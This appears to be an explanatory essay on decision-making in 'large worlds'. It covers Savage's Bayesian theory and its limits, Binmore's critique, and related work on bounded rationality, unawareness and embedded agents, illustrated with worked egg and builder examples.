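# Decision-making in large worlds, where consequences cannot all be listed in advance

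## What is a small world, and what makes a world large?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. The version most economists and statisticians learn, usually called Bayesian decision theory, comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. In this theory, a chooser should give every possible state of affairs a probability and every possible result a number for how good it is, then take the act with the highest probability-weighted average. When evidence arrives, the chooser should revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the formula that turns the probability held before the evidence (the prior) into the one to hold after it (the posterior).

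Savage offered this as a method for small worlds, his term for decision problems whose states, acts and consequences the chooser can list and examine in full before choosing. In a large world nobody can list and examine them all, and people notice some possibilities only when they happen.

### The omelette

Savage introduces his terms with the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg may be rotten, and it will go to waste unless the cook uses it in the omelette. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

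| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

A state is a full description of how things might be, "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed" in Savage's words. The table has two states, because this cook cares only whether the egg is sound. A consequence is what the cook ends up with, and the table has six. An act assigns a consequence to each state, so each act is a row of the table. If two acts have the same consequence in every state, the theory treats them as one.

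Savage puts no numbers on the omelette, so suppose the following. A six-egg omelette is worth 10 to the cook and a five-egg omelette 8. Ending up with no omelette and five good eggs destroyed is worth 0, with the loss of the eggs already counted in. Washing a saucer takes off 1, and so does throwing away the sixth egg when it was good. These numbers are utilities. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act yields there:

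EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s))

If the cook gives the egg an 80% chance of being good, the three acts come out like this:

- Bowl: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0
- Saucer: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6
- Throw away: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2

Using the saucer is the best act here, and with these utilities it stays the best for any probability between one third and seven eighths that the egg is good. Above that range the cook should break the egg into the bowl, and below it the cook should throw the egg away.

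### What the axioms require and what the theorem delivers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, and derived the utilities from a person's preferences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage derived both from preferences, by looking at bets. For example, someone has a brown egg and a white one, and you offer them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good, promising to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If they pick the brown egg, then for them it is more likely to be good than the white one.

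For such bets to add up to a set of probabilities, the person's preferences have to meet some conditions. Savage has seven, which he calls postulates. In outline:

- The person can rank any two acts (possibly as equally good), and the ranking contains no circles.
- Where two acts have the same consequences, those shared consequences make no difference to which act is better. Savage motivates this with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should buy without waiting for the result. This is the sure-thing principle.
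- Learning that some event has happened never changes which of two consequences is better.
- Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- The person prefers something to something else.
- The states divide finely enough that adding or removing a very unlikely event never reverses a strict preference.
- A last, technical condition extends the sure-thing principle to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

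The fine-division condition requires infinitely many states, so the two-column omelette table does not satisfy the axioms on its own. The usual remedy is to imagine that the cook can also toss a coin any number of times.

The theorem then states that a person whose preferences meet these conditions ranks acts as though by their expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits those preferences, and only one utility scale, apart from the choice of its zero and unit. Savage mainly wanted to use the axioms to check his own decisions, as logic is used to check beliefs. Satisfying them does not make a person's probabilities accurate. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at the wheel and bets accordingly. Her probabilities differ from the wheel's true odds, yet she can satisfy every axiom.

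### Two proverbs

To draw the omelette table, one must first list all the states, acts and consequences. Savage saw that readers might object to this, and he replied to two versions of the objection.

If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage answers, the table needs four states: the egg is good or rotten, and a rotten egg would or would not spoil the omelette. If a ruined omelette leads to a further decision about breakfast, the table needs more acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". The cook then chooses a single plan now instead of making a chain of decisions.

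Both repairs work, but each requires somebody to identify what the table lacked. If the cook has never heard that an egg can look and smell sound and still carry salmonella, the procedure will not add a column for that possibility. The repairs also make the table grow quickly. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 states. With six consequences, two states allow 36 acts and four states allow 1,296. A cook could actually choose few of these acts, but deriving probabilities depends on preferences among hypothetical acts as well as available ones.

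Savage sums up this attitude with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite attitude with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would mean choosing one policy for one's whole life, in every detail, in light of every state the world might be in. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it, and adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

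Binmore reads the passage as a ban on using the theory outside small worlds. This seems fair in substance. Although the words "utterly ridiculous" strictly refer to the lifelong plan, the remark about picnics applies the limit to very ordinary decisions. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Probability Management, 2020), Savage's son reads his father in much the same way, taking the axioms to be for worlds whose possibilities one can list.

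Savage kept the theory all the same. He argued that "cross that bridge when you come to it" means confining attention to a part of the world small enough for "look before you leap" to apply. He admitted that he had no rule for choosing that part, and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

A later chapter of the book shows what can go wrong with the cut. A man called Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of the convertible depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on illness in the family and on inflation. The simplest analysis leaves these uncertainties out and treats the three results as certain. So what Savage calls a consequence in the small world is a gamble in the larger one, which he calls the grand world.

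This can distort the probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one are equally likely, and a convertible is worth 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one. Someone offers him bets on the weather with the car as the prize. A ticket that wins if the summer is hot is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him, and a ticket that wins if it is cool is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. His choices will be consistent, and they will fit a probability of 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75% for a hot summer, even though he believes it is 50%. Savage uses the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world like this, which satisfies all the axioms but yields the wrong probabilities. He thought people were unlikely to be fooled by one in practice. But he could not find a usable test for it that did not refer to the grand world, and he considered that a reason for caution.

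### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

The economist Frank Knight marked off problems that resist calculation before Savage did. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. This second category is broad, so it helps to divide it.

Under risk, the chooser knows the possible states and their probabilities, as when a cook knows that one egg in ten from a supplier is rotten. Under ambiguity, the chooser can name the states but does not know their probabilities, as with an egg from a box of unknown age. Under unawareness, the chooser has not thought of some state, act or consequence. A cook who has never considered that an egg might carry salmonella is in this position.

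Savage's axioms leave no separate place for ambiguity, because anyone who satisfies them acts as though every event had a definite probability. Binmore notes that the usual illustration is a horse race, where nobody can supply objective odds. Whether people ought to act as the axioms require is an old dispute, but it concerns small worlds, where the table is complete and only the probabilities are in doubt. Often that doubt doesn't affect the choice. If a cook with the utilities above can say only that the egg is "probably fine, but not certain", using the saucer is the right choice for most of the probabilities that fit that description. Unawareness is a different problem because the table itself is incomplete.

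A decision can also be difficult when no facts are missing. Savage's examples of things a person might be uncertain about include the decimal expansion of π. Anyone could work out its ten-thousandth digit by logic alone, given enough time, but most people asked to bet on that digit would be guessing. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon coined the term bounded rationality for choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing capacity. Binmore takes from Simon the point that such an agent must also decide how to use the capacity it has, and that nobody has a formal model of how to do so. Savage considered treating thinking as one more act, with its time and effort taken into account, but suspected that this led to an endless regress, because deciding how long to think also takes thought. Simon's answer was to stop searching once an option is good enough.

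### What authors mean by a large world

These difficulties are different enough that authors who write "large world" (or "big world") are often not talking about the same thing.

For Savage and Binmore, a world is large when there is too much in it to examine beforehand. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* uses proverbs to define the terms. A world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. In chess, for example, the rules determine every legal position, so a complete list exists in principle, but no player can go through it. In this sense of "large", more computing power helps, and a problem that is large for one player may be smaller for another.

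Other writers call a world large when some of its states or consequences are unknown. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies the simple rules people use to make decisions, applies the term to situations where part of the relevant information is unknown, so nobody could write out the full list however long they worked at it. Binmore's usage extends this far too, as his example of Isaac Newton shows. Nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light cannot simply be added together. He had no reason to list that possibility, and more time working with the physics he had would not obviously have led him to it.

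In a third usage, a world's size is relative to the mind or machine that faces the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) defines this formally. A person tries to learn which of N possible states is the true one, and in every period makes a guess and then receives a noisy signal. The person has only M memory states, rather than an exact probability for each possible state, and each signal moves them from one memory state to another according to a fixed rule. The world is small when N/M is small.

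An example shows the effect of the ratio. Suppose there are two possible states, and each signal points to the true one 70% of the time. Someone with two memory states can do no better than guess whichever state the last signal indicated, so they will be right 70% of the time, however many signals they see. Someone with four memory states can arrange them as a ladder, moving one rung up or down with each signal and guessing one state from the top two rungs and the other from the bottom two. In the long run, they will be right about 84% of the time. A perfect Bayesian, who in effect counts every signal, approaches certainty.

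Leung proves more generally that long-run behaviour approaches the Bayesian's as N/M approaches zero. When the ratio is large, it can be best to ignore some states and save the memory for the others. In Leung's example, a person learns about their own ability and a teammate's from the results of their joint work. If the person's memory is small, it may be best for them never to consider that their own ability is low, and to learn only about the teammate. Two people who both do this can see the same unending run of bad results and blame each other throughout, which looks like overconfidence to an observer.

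This differs from the problem that concerned Savage, because the person in the model has a complete list of states, a prior over them, and full knowledge of how the signals arise. For most of the analysis, Leung also assumes that M is at least as large as N. The person uses the best available updating rule, chosen before the first signal, but finding that rule is a harder problem than they could solve with M memory states. The results therefore show what is lost when memory is limited, but they cannot be used to decide what to do about an event that nobody had considered.

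Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, have a related idea called the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed presented it in a 2023 talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), and he and Richard Sutton published it the following year. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it cannot represent the best policy even in principle. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Javed and Sutton's argument that faster computers will not close this gap, because more computing power also makes the world more complex. For example, a trading firm that buys faster machines has to compete with other firms that have bought them too. The argument is a conjecture about how computing power and the world's complexity will grow, and the same work contrasts it with a rival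 conjecture that larger models converge on a common and accurate picture of reality.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to do without the conjecture. They model the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as one can build a working computer from cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on and off by a simple local rule. Because the agent is part of the environment, it always has less capacity than the whole, however much capacity it is given. They also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This second result depends on a goal they devised, which rewards an agent for behaviour that keeps growing more complex while staying predictable to the agent itself. The result may not hold for agents with other goals.

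Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant had already described the underlying difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent larger than its environment could keep an exact model of it and work out the consequences of every action, as the omelette table requires. An agent inside its environment would have to include itself in the model, and a complete model of itself would take up all the space it has.

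### When someone else does the choosing

The examples so far have had one person choosing, with uncertainty only about eggs, weather or physics. But many decisions are about setting the terms on which someone else will choose. An employer sets a bonus, a regulator sets a rule, and the people who train an AI system set its rewards. In this report, a designer is anyone who sets such terms.

Suppose a café owner offers the cook a bonus for every omelette served within five minutes. The owner's table still needs columns for the good egg and the rotten egg, but it also needs columns for how the cook will respond to the bonus, since a state must include everything relevant. The cook might stop using the saucer, which saves time but sometimes ruins an omelette. If the cook has only the three original acts and gets ten doubtful eggs in a morning, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to handle them, not counting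 those in which the cook reacts to how earlier eggs turned out.

The owner could in principle work through those. But the cook may also do something outside the three acts, such as breaking all the eggs at dawn or serving four-egg omelettes because they set faster. Game theory handles a second chooser by including that person's available acts and payoffs in the description of the game, and Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition. The owner has no such description. The cook is making up part of it during the shift, with knowledge of the kitchen that the owner lacks.

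So the designer's problem is large in two ways. The designer may fail to foresee what the world will do, and may also fail to foresee what the agent will think of doing in response. The designer cannot always predict the agent by modelling it in full, for much the same reason that Demski and Garrabrant give about self-models. If the agent has as much capacity as the designer, a complete model of it would use all of the designer's capacity.

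## Why does Binmore say that Bayesian decision theory fails in a large world?

A café owner who cannot list everything the cook might do could still try to use Savage's theory. The owner would write down as much of the table as possible, put probabilities on it, and revise them by Bayes' rule as the morning went on. Many economists regard this as the only rational way to proceed. Ken Binmore argued against that view in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007) and at book length in *Rational Decisions* (2008). He states the argument most compactly in his 2017 paper on the foundations of decision theory.

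Binmore does not dispute Savage's theorem, but he objects that it rests on preparatory work that Savage assumed the chooser had already finished, and that nobody can finish in a large world. When something happens that the chooser had not considered, there is no longer an argument for revising beliefs by Bayes' rule rather than in some other way.

### Consistency without accuracy

A person can satisfy Savage's axioms and still have inaccurate probabilities, like the gambler who feels lucky at the wheel. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a more extreme case, a deluded graduate student who may satisfy every axiom. He is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world, and then he fails his exams. Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1, so he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him.

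Binmore points out that physicists don't always insist on consistency. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Physicists weigh consistency against accuracy, but Savage's axioms cover only consistency.

Binmore also distinguishes three meanings of "probability". An objective probability is a long-run frequency, like that of a number on a roulette wheel. A subjective probability is the degree of belief that a person's bets reveal, and it can differ between people. A logical probability would be the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, so it would have to be the same for everyone. Savage's theory yields subjective probabilities, but Binmore argues that many Bayesians treat them as logical ones, as if a theorem about how a consistent person bets could establish what everyone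 should believe.

The distinction matters because the reasons for following Bayes' rule differ in each case. For objective probabilities, counting is enough to justify the rule. Suppose someone rolls a fair die many times, and you want the probability of a 3 or less given that the number is odd. If you cross out the even rolls, about two thirds of those left will be 1s and 3s, so the probability is two thirds.

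Nobody can count frequencies for a subjective probability, so Savage used the sure-thing principle. He considered bets that pay the same as each other if an event F doesn't happen, and treated a person's preferences among them as the preferences they would have after learning that F had happened. But the person forms these preferences before F happens. To follow Bayes' rule, they must keep the same judgement afterwards, which is reasonable only if they thought properly about F in advance.

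### How Savage would build a prior

Savage's own behaviour shows why he valued consistency. Over lunch in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some gambles. One can describe them as lotteries with a hundred tickets, which is how Savage later laid them out:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
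| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage preferred A to B and D to C, as many people do. But A and B have the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. By the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect either choice, and without them the two choices are identical. Savage decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind about C and D.

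On Binmore's reading, Savage wanted people to treat their beliefs in the same way. Binmore calls his chooser Alice, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Alice imagines one possible course of future evidence and asks herself what probabilities she would hold after seeing it.
2. She does the same for every other possible course of evidence.
3. Her answers will probably contradict one another. She revises them, taking account of how confident she is in each, until they agree.
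4. She works out the single prior from which Bayes' rule would produce all these revised posteriors.

Suppose a cook starts buying eggs from a new supplier. The cook thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplier is careless and a 20% chance that the first egg will be rotten. The cook would put the chance of carelessness at 90% after a rotten egg and leave it at 30% after a good one. These judgements are inconsistent, because the average of the two later figures, weighted by the chance of each, should equal the present figure of 30%, but it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. The cook then decides that a good egg should be a little reassuring, and lowers the chance of carelessness after one to 15%. The average is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%, so the judgements are consistent.

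The prior that follows from these numbers is 18% for a careless supplier and a rotten egg, 12% for a careless supplier and a good egg, 2% for a careful supplier and a rotten egg, and 68% for a careful supplier and a good egg. If the first egg is then rotten, Bayes' rule gives 18 / (18 + 2) = 90% for carelessness, which is the number the cook put in. Binmore therefore calls the rule a "mere book-keeping tool" in this setting, because it only saves the cook from having to remember all the posteriors. The cook did the thinking earlier, when deciding what a good egg ought to show.

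Consistency is worth having here because the cook reached it by finding contradictions and rethinking the judgements behind them. This work can also add states to the list. For example, the cook might think of salmonella while imagining a week in which the eggs look good but customers fall ill. Once the work is complete, no event can surprise the cook, who has already considered every one.

Most modern Bayesians work in the other direction, beginning with a prior and deducing the posteriors from it. The formulas are the same, but someone who starts with the prior has not done the thinking that made consistency valuable.

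This account of Savage is a reconstruction. Binmore supports it with Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's summary of Savage's views in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, which describes a person making snap judgements, then checking and modifying them until a prior emerges. It is less clear that Savage had this procedure in mind in his passage about the two proverbs, which is mainly about plans of action. But the argument doesn't depend on whether this reading of Savage is right. Anyone who recommends consistency should explain what it is good for, and Binmore explains why it would be good for Alice.

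### When the survey cannot be finished

The number of cases to imagine grows very quickly with the number of observations. If the cook expects 20 observations, each with a yes-or-no answer, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible courses of evidence. Considering one a minute without a break would take about two years. With 30 observations there are more than a billion, which would take about 2,000 years. The cook would then still have to make the judgments about these cases consistent with one another.

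Statisticians can reduce the number of cases by assuming that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Then only the number of rotten eggs matters, so 20 eggs give 21 cases. This assumption is often sensible, but it rules out a supplier who grows careless over time or a delivery that spent a day in the sun, so the cook needs to have considered such possibilities before relying on it.

Someone with limited time will examine the likely cases carefully and the unlikely ones hardly at all. Suppose the cook has thought only briefly about customers falling ill, and judges that three customers are twice as likely to fall ill from the fish as from the eggs. Then three customers do fall ill. Bayes' rule raises the probability of both explanations in the same proportion, so the cook must still think the fish twice as likely. But the news makes the cook think carefully about it for the first time.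 The cook works out that an egg can smell fine and still be dangerous, and now considers the eggs the more likely cause.

If the cook had already fully thought through this situation, the change of mind would be a mistake. But the cook had not, and it would be foolish to refuse to think about a problem once it arises just because of an earlier, hasty judgement. Binmore makes this point about unforeseen events in general, which he calls "black swans", a term he borrows from Nassim Taleb. His main example is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. He grants that the experts would have done better if they had tried harder, but thinks no amount of effort would have let them examine everything.

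Bayes' rule comes from the formula P(E and F) = P(E given F) × P(F). Binmore argues that insisting on the rule in a large world assumes that Alice's judgement about E given F will stay the same when F actually happens, which is in doubt if she never examined F. This is his reply to the many people who would say that the rule needs no defence because it is part of what "probability" means.

Binmore shows that Savage's reason for following Bayes' rule no longer applies after an unforeseen event. He does not show that the rule then gives wrong answers, or that any other rule gives better ones. He also does not object to Alice using the rule between surprises, and his own extension of the theory, which uses upper and lower probabilities, keeps the rule for those periods.

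### The comparison with geometry

Binmore compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to people who believe in a flat earth. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and anyone in ancient Greece who measured a triangle in a field would have found a total very close to that. But the rule is false for large triangles on the surface of a globe. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, has three right angles, for a total of 270 degrees.

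Euclid's proofs contain no error, and his geometry is still the right one for laying out a field. It fails on curved surfaces because it assumes, without saying so, that the surface is flat. Binmore thinks Savage's theory similarly assumes that Alice has finished her survey. That assumption isn't among the seven axioms, so someone who reads only the axioms won't notice when it fails.

Critics of Savage usually concentrate on the sure-thing principle, much as mathematicians concentrated for centuries on Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Binmore's comparison suggests that before replacing an axiom, one should ask what setting the whole system was for and how the new setting differs. But the comparison doesn't show how large the error will be. We can calculate how far the angles of a triangle on the earth's surface will depart from 180 degrees, but nobody has a similar formula for how badly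 a Bayesian will do in a world of a given size.

### Priors drawn from ignorance

Instead of having Alice obtain her prior by examining posteriors, some Bayesians imagine her before she had any evidence and ask what a rational person would believe then. The game theorist John Harsanyi held that all rational people in complete ignorance would have the same prior. To find it, his followers usually use the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one event more likely than another should give them equal probabilities.

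The probability depends on how the cook lists the possibilities. If the cook lists "good" and "rotten" and treats them as equally likely, an egg has a 50% chance of being good. Adding "smells fine but carries salmonella" to the list lowers that chance to a third, although the cook has learned nothing about the egg.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) give a purer example. You see a poster for a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites", and you don't know what either word means or even what subject the lecture is on. What is the probability that all cydophines are abordites? One half seems neutral, since either they are or they aren't. But the two classes could be related in four ways: all cydophines could be abordites, all abordites could be cydophines, the classes could be separate, or membership in one could imply nothing about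 membership in the other. Treating these four as equally likely gives one quarter.

Binmore has the same objection to any method that derives the prior from the list of states alone. This includes the more sophisticated method of choosing the prior with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the known facts allow. These methods all assume that the list will never need revising. Binmore asks how Alice can be so sure of the list when she is supposed to know nothing about how likely each state is.

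More evidence cannot correct a prior that leaves out the truth. The common answer that the prior hardly matters, because evidence will correct it, relies on theorems that assume a finite list of states, a prior that gives each state some probability, and a true distribution to converge to.

### What Binmore concedes

Binmore accepts much of Bayesian practice. He thinks Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good as any current modelling tool, and he accepts all its uses in game theory because he counts games as small worlds. He also accepts Bayesian statistics when the statistician defends a prior by showing that similar priors have worked well on similar problems. That record of success is an imperfect substitute for Savage's survey, but it connects the prior to the world.

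This second concession applies to many decisions. Binmore would not object to an insurer who prices fire cover from decades of claims, even though nobody could list every way a house can catch fire. He rejects the claim that Bayesian decision theory is the only rational way to decide about anything, including matters with no record to draw on.

### When a consequence turns out to be a gamble

The argument so far has been about beliefs, but Savage found a related difficulty with consequences. In section 5.5 of his book, Jones's convertible is a final result in the small world but a gamble in the grand world. Overlooking such a gamble can distort a person's probabilities, as it did in Jones's case, and can also reverse a choice.

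Suppose a builder can bid for a contract or accept other work worth a sure 4. Winning the contract is worth 10, losing it is worth 0, and the chance of winning is 0.6. Bidding is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the builder should bid. But a more detailed description splits winning into two equally likely outcomes. The contract is worth 10 if the ground is good and −4 if it is bad. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, bidding is worth only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the builder should take the other work. The choice reverses once the chance of bad ground exceeds about 24%.

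A defender of the theory can say that 10 was the wrong number, because the utility of winning should already have been an average over everything that winning might lead to. This is correct, but it means that the builder can trust the simple table only after examining the detailed one. The detailed table has the same problem, because −4 is also an average over further possibilities, such as an insurer paying for some of the damage or the client sharing the cost. The builder would have to keep adding detail until the table described the grand world, where nothing relevant is left out, and no builder can do that.

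Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, gives up on that ideal. He treats each table as an argument for an act, which a better argument can defeat. In his example, he is choosing between an Alfa Romeo and an economy car to rent on a work trip. With a 40% chance that his department pays, the Alfa is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, against 2 for the economy car. When he also considers his department chairman's reaction, the values 10 and −1 become 8 and −4. The Alfa is then worth only 0.8, so he should rent the economy car. Loui expects such reversals to happen often. He recommends that people enlarge their tables while they have time, then act on the best argument they have found.

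The statistician Glenn Shafer had taken a similar view of Savage's theory in *Savage Revisited* (1986). He argues that calculating expected utility means comparing a person's problem to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The comparison may be convincing in some cases but weak in others, where a different kind of argument would be better. On this view, the builder's first calculation was a weak argument because it treated winning a contract like winning a prize of known value, but it was not irrational.

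### Expected utility as an ideal to approximate

Many Bayesians accept that no one can carry out the full calculation, but see it as an ideal that people with limited time and memory should approximate as closely as they can. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, works out when this is possible.

Laskey's agent forecasts a series of events, such as whether each new patient has a certain disease. She has a finite set of models and believes that a weighted average of all their forecasts would be accurate, but she cannot compute it. She can handle only two models at a time, the one she is using and one rival. In each period she keeps whichever of the two is more probable, given her prior and all the data so far, and then picks a new rival. Laskey proves that the agent's forecasts will approach those of the full average if one of the models is correct and the agent never stops returning to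 each model.

This answers part of Binmore's argument by showing that someone can get close to the Bayesian result without examining everything at once, or even holding everything in mind. If a large world were only a small world with too many rows and columns, a long enough search could eventually deal with it.

But the conditions are demanding. Each time the agent considers a rival model, she has to check it against every past observation, so she can never forget any of them. Laskey also finds that an agent who compares models only on data from the latest trial period does not converge. For example, suppose 10% of eggs are rotten, the cook's current model predicts exactly that, and a rival model predicts 50%. If the two start out equally probable and the cook judges them on two eggs, she will choose the worse model whenever at least one egg is rotten, which happens 19% of the time. With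 ten eggs she will choose it about 7% of the time, and with twenty about 1%. Longer trials make this error rarer, but they also mean the cook keeps a bad model for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them.

Unforeseen events are a greater problem. The set of models contains everything the agent will ever be able to consider, and the main theorem assumes that the truth is among them. Laskey finds that if it isn't, an agent who remembers everything will, under suitable conditions, settle on the model with the best average score. A model's score depends on how much probability it gave to what happened. The chosen model may be very good or only the least bad in the set. Laskey also points out that real forecasters cannot wait forever. How well they do in the meantime depends on how they come up with new models, which her theorem barely covers.

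### A state for "something else"

Another reply is to add a "something else" column to the table for everything the chooser has not thought of. This makes the list of possibilities complete by definition.

The new column needs a probability and a utility like any other. Suppose the builder starts from the first simple table and allows a 5% chance that winning leads to something unforeseen. Otherwise, winning is still worth 10. If the unforeseen result is worth u, bidding is worth 0.6 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × u), which exceeds the sure 4 only if u is greater than about −57. The builder cannot tell whether to expect something better or worse than that, because the column covers everything from a minor delay to bankruptcy to an unexpected windfall, and there is no way to average results without knowing what they are. In Savage's terms, the column is not a state, because a state leaves no relevant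 aspect undescribed.

The column also gives no help when something unforeseen happens, which is when it is most needed. Bayes' rule then moves all the probability to "something else". The builder knows for certain that something unforeseen has happened, but has no probabilities for what it means or what will follow.

Economists have a more ambitious version of this reply. It uses what Gilboa and colleagues call the Grand State Space, in which each state answers every question that could ever matter, including how people obtain information and what they should infer from it. Learning therefore consists only of ruling out states. Harsanyi made the approach popular by showing that a game theorist could treat a player's unknown goals in the same way as an unknown hand of cards.

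Gilboa and colleagues accept this as an elegant way to think about uncertainty, but see no rational way to choose the probabilities. Any fact that might help someone choose a prior is already part of the description of the states. The prior must therefore describe what the person believed before learning any of these facts, which leaves nothing to base it on.

Past experience can sometimes substitute for a complete list of consequences. If a building firm has completed 200 contracts and knows that surprises have cost it 8% on average, it can set aside 8% without predicting the next surprise. This is good practice, and it falls under Binmore's concession about priors that have worked before. It is less useful for a firm's first contract in a new country, or for a surprise much larger than any in its records.

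### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Bayesians use examples like this to argue that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be exploited.

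They have a similar argument for Bayes' rule. The cook from earlier puts the chance that the supplier is careless at 90% if the first egg is rotten. Suppose a bookmaker knows that, after actually seeing a rotten egg, the cook will say 50%. The bookmaker sells the cook a ticket for 90 cents that pays a dollar if the supplier is careless, with a full refund if the egg is good. If the egg is rotten, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, and the cook has lost 40 cents. If the egg is good, no money is lost on the ticket, but the bookmaker can add a small side bet on the egg that makes the cook lose either way.

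To make a Dutch book against the cook, the bookmaker has to offer a bet on the rotten egg before it appears and know how the cook will react to it. Neither is possible with an event that nobody has thought of. A bookmaker can therefore use a Dutch book to exploit departures from Bayes' rule only for events that somebody has already listed.

Binmore adds that these arguments require Alice to take one side of every bet she is offered, and questions whether any financier has ever felt bound to do this. Loui makes a related point about people who change their minds as they think. Such a person might choose one act now and favour another after more thought. Doing both would guarantee a loss, but nobody who has committed to the first act would then take the second, so the loss stays hypothetical.

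### Weaker assumptions

One might try to rescue the theory by weakening its assumptions. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) shows that Savage's theory can do without two of its strongest assumptions.

One of them concerns constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Savage's proof needs one for every consequence. For the cook, there must be an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten, and the cook has to compare this impossible act with the real options. Gaifman and Liu need only two constant acts, one better than the other. With these they can assign a utility to every consequence that could really occur, as long as each act has a finite number of possible consequences. They think this is all a theory of decisions needs to do.

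The other assumption in Savage's proof is that a person who can consider each event in an infinite sequence can also consider the event that at least one of them happens. Savage thought this requirement odd but saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu avoided it with a new method of dividing events into ever smaller pieces. Their version can work with a list of events that someone could build up step by step from finite lists, whereas Savage's requires a person to be able to compare a larger infinity of events.

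These are substantial improvements, but they don't affect Binmore's argument. Gaifman and Liu's chooser still has unlimited powers of logic and calculation and starts with a given set of states. They say that by "realistic" they mean only that the chooser should not have to treat impossible things as if they were real. Binmore's Alice has the opposite problem, because she has left out things that are possible.

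### Being consistent about numbers with no support

Gilboa and colleagues make a separate argument against Savage's axioms as a standard of rationality. Unlike Binmore's argument, which depends on the list of states being unfinished, theirs applies even when the list is complete, if the person has no good reason to choose one set of probabilities over another.

They imagine a public health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may itself cause some, and nobody knows how many to expect either way. The official could pick a probability at random, act on it and be perfectly consistent. But some babies will probably die whatever the official decides, and the official could not justify the decision to their parents by saying "I had to choose a number". In another example, a government suspects that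 a hostile country is building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree. If a probability of 90% leads to war and 20% leads to peace, it would be irrational to adopt 90% merely because Savage's axioms require some number.

Gilboa and colleagues think rationality requires at least two things, that a person's choices be consistent with each other and that their beliefs have some support in evidence or reasoning. These requirements can conflict, as moral principles can. Most people think it is good to give money to a beggar, and also that equally poor people deserve equal help, but nobody can give to every poor person. People accept compromises in such cases, and Gilboa and colleagues think they should also do so when the requirements of rationality conflict.

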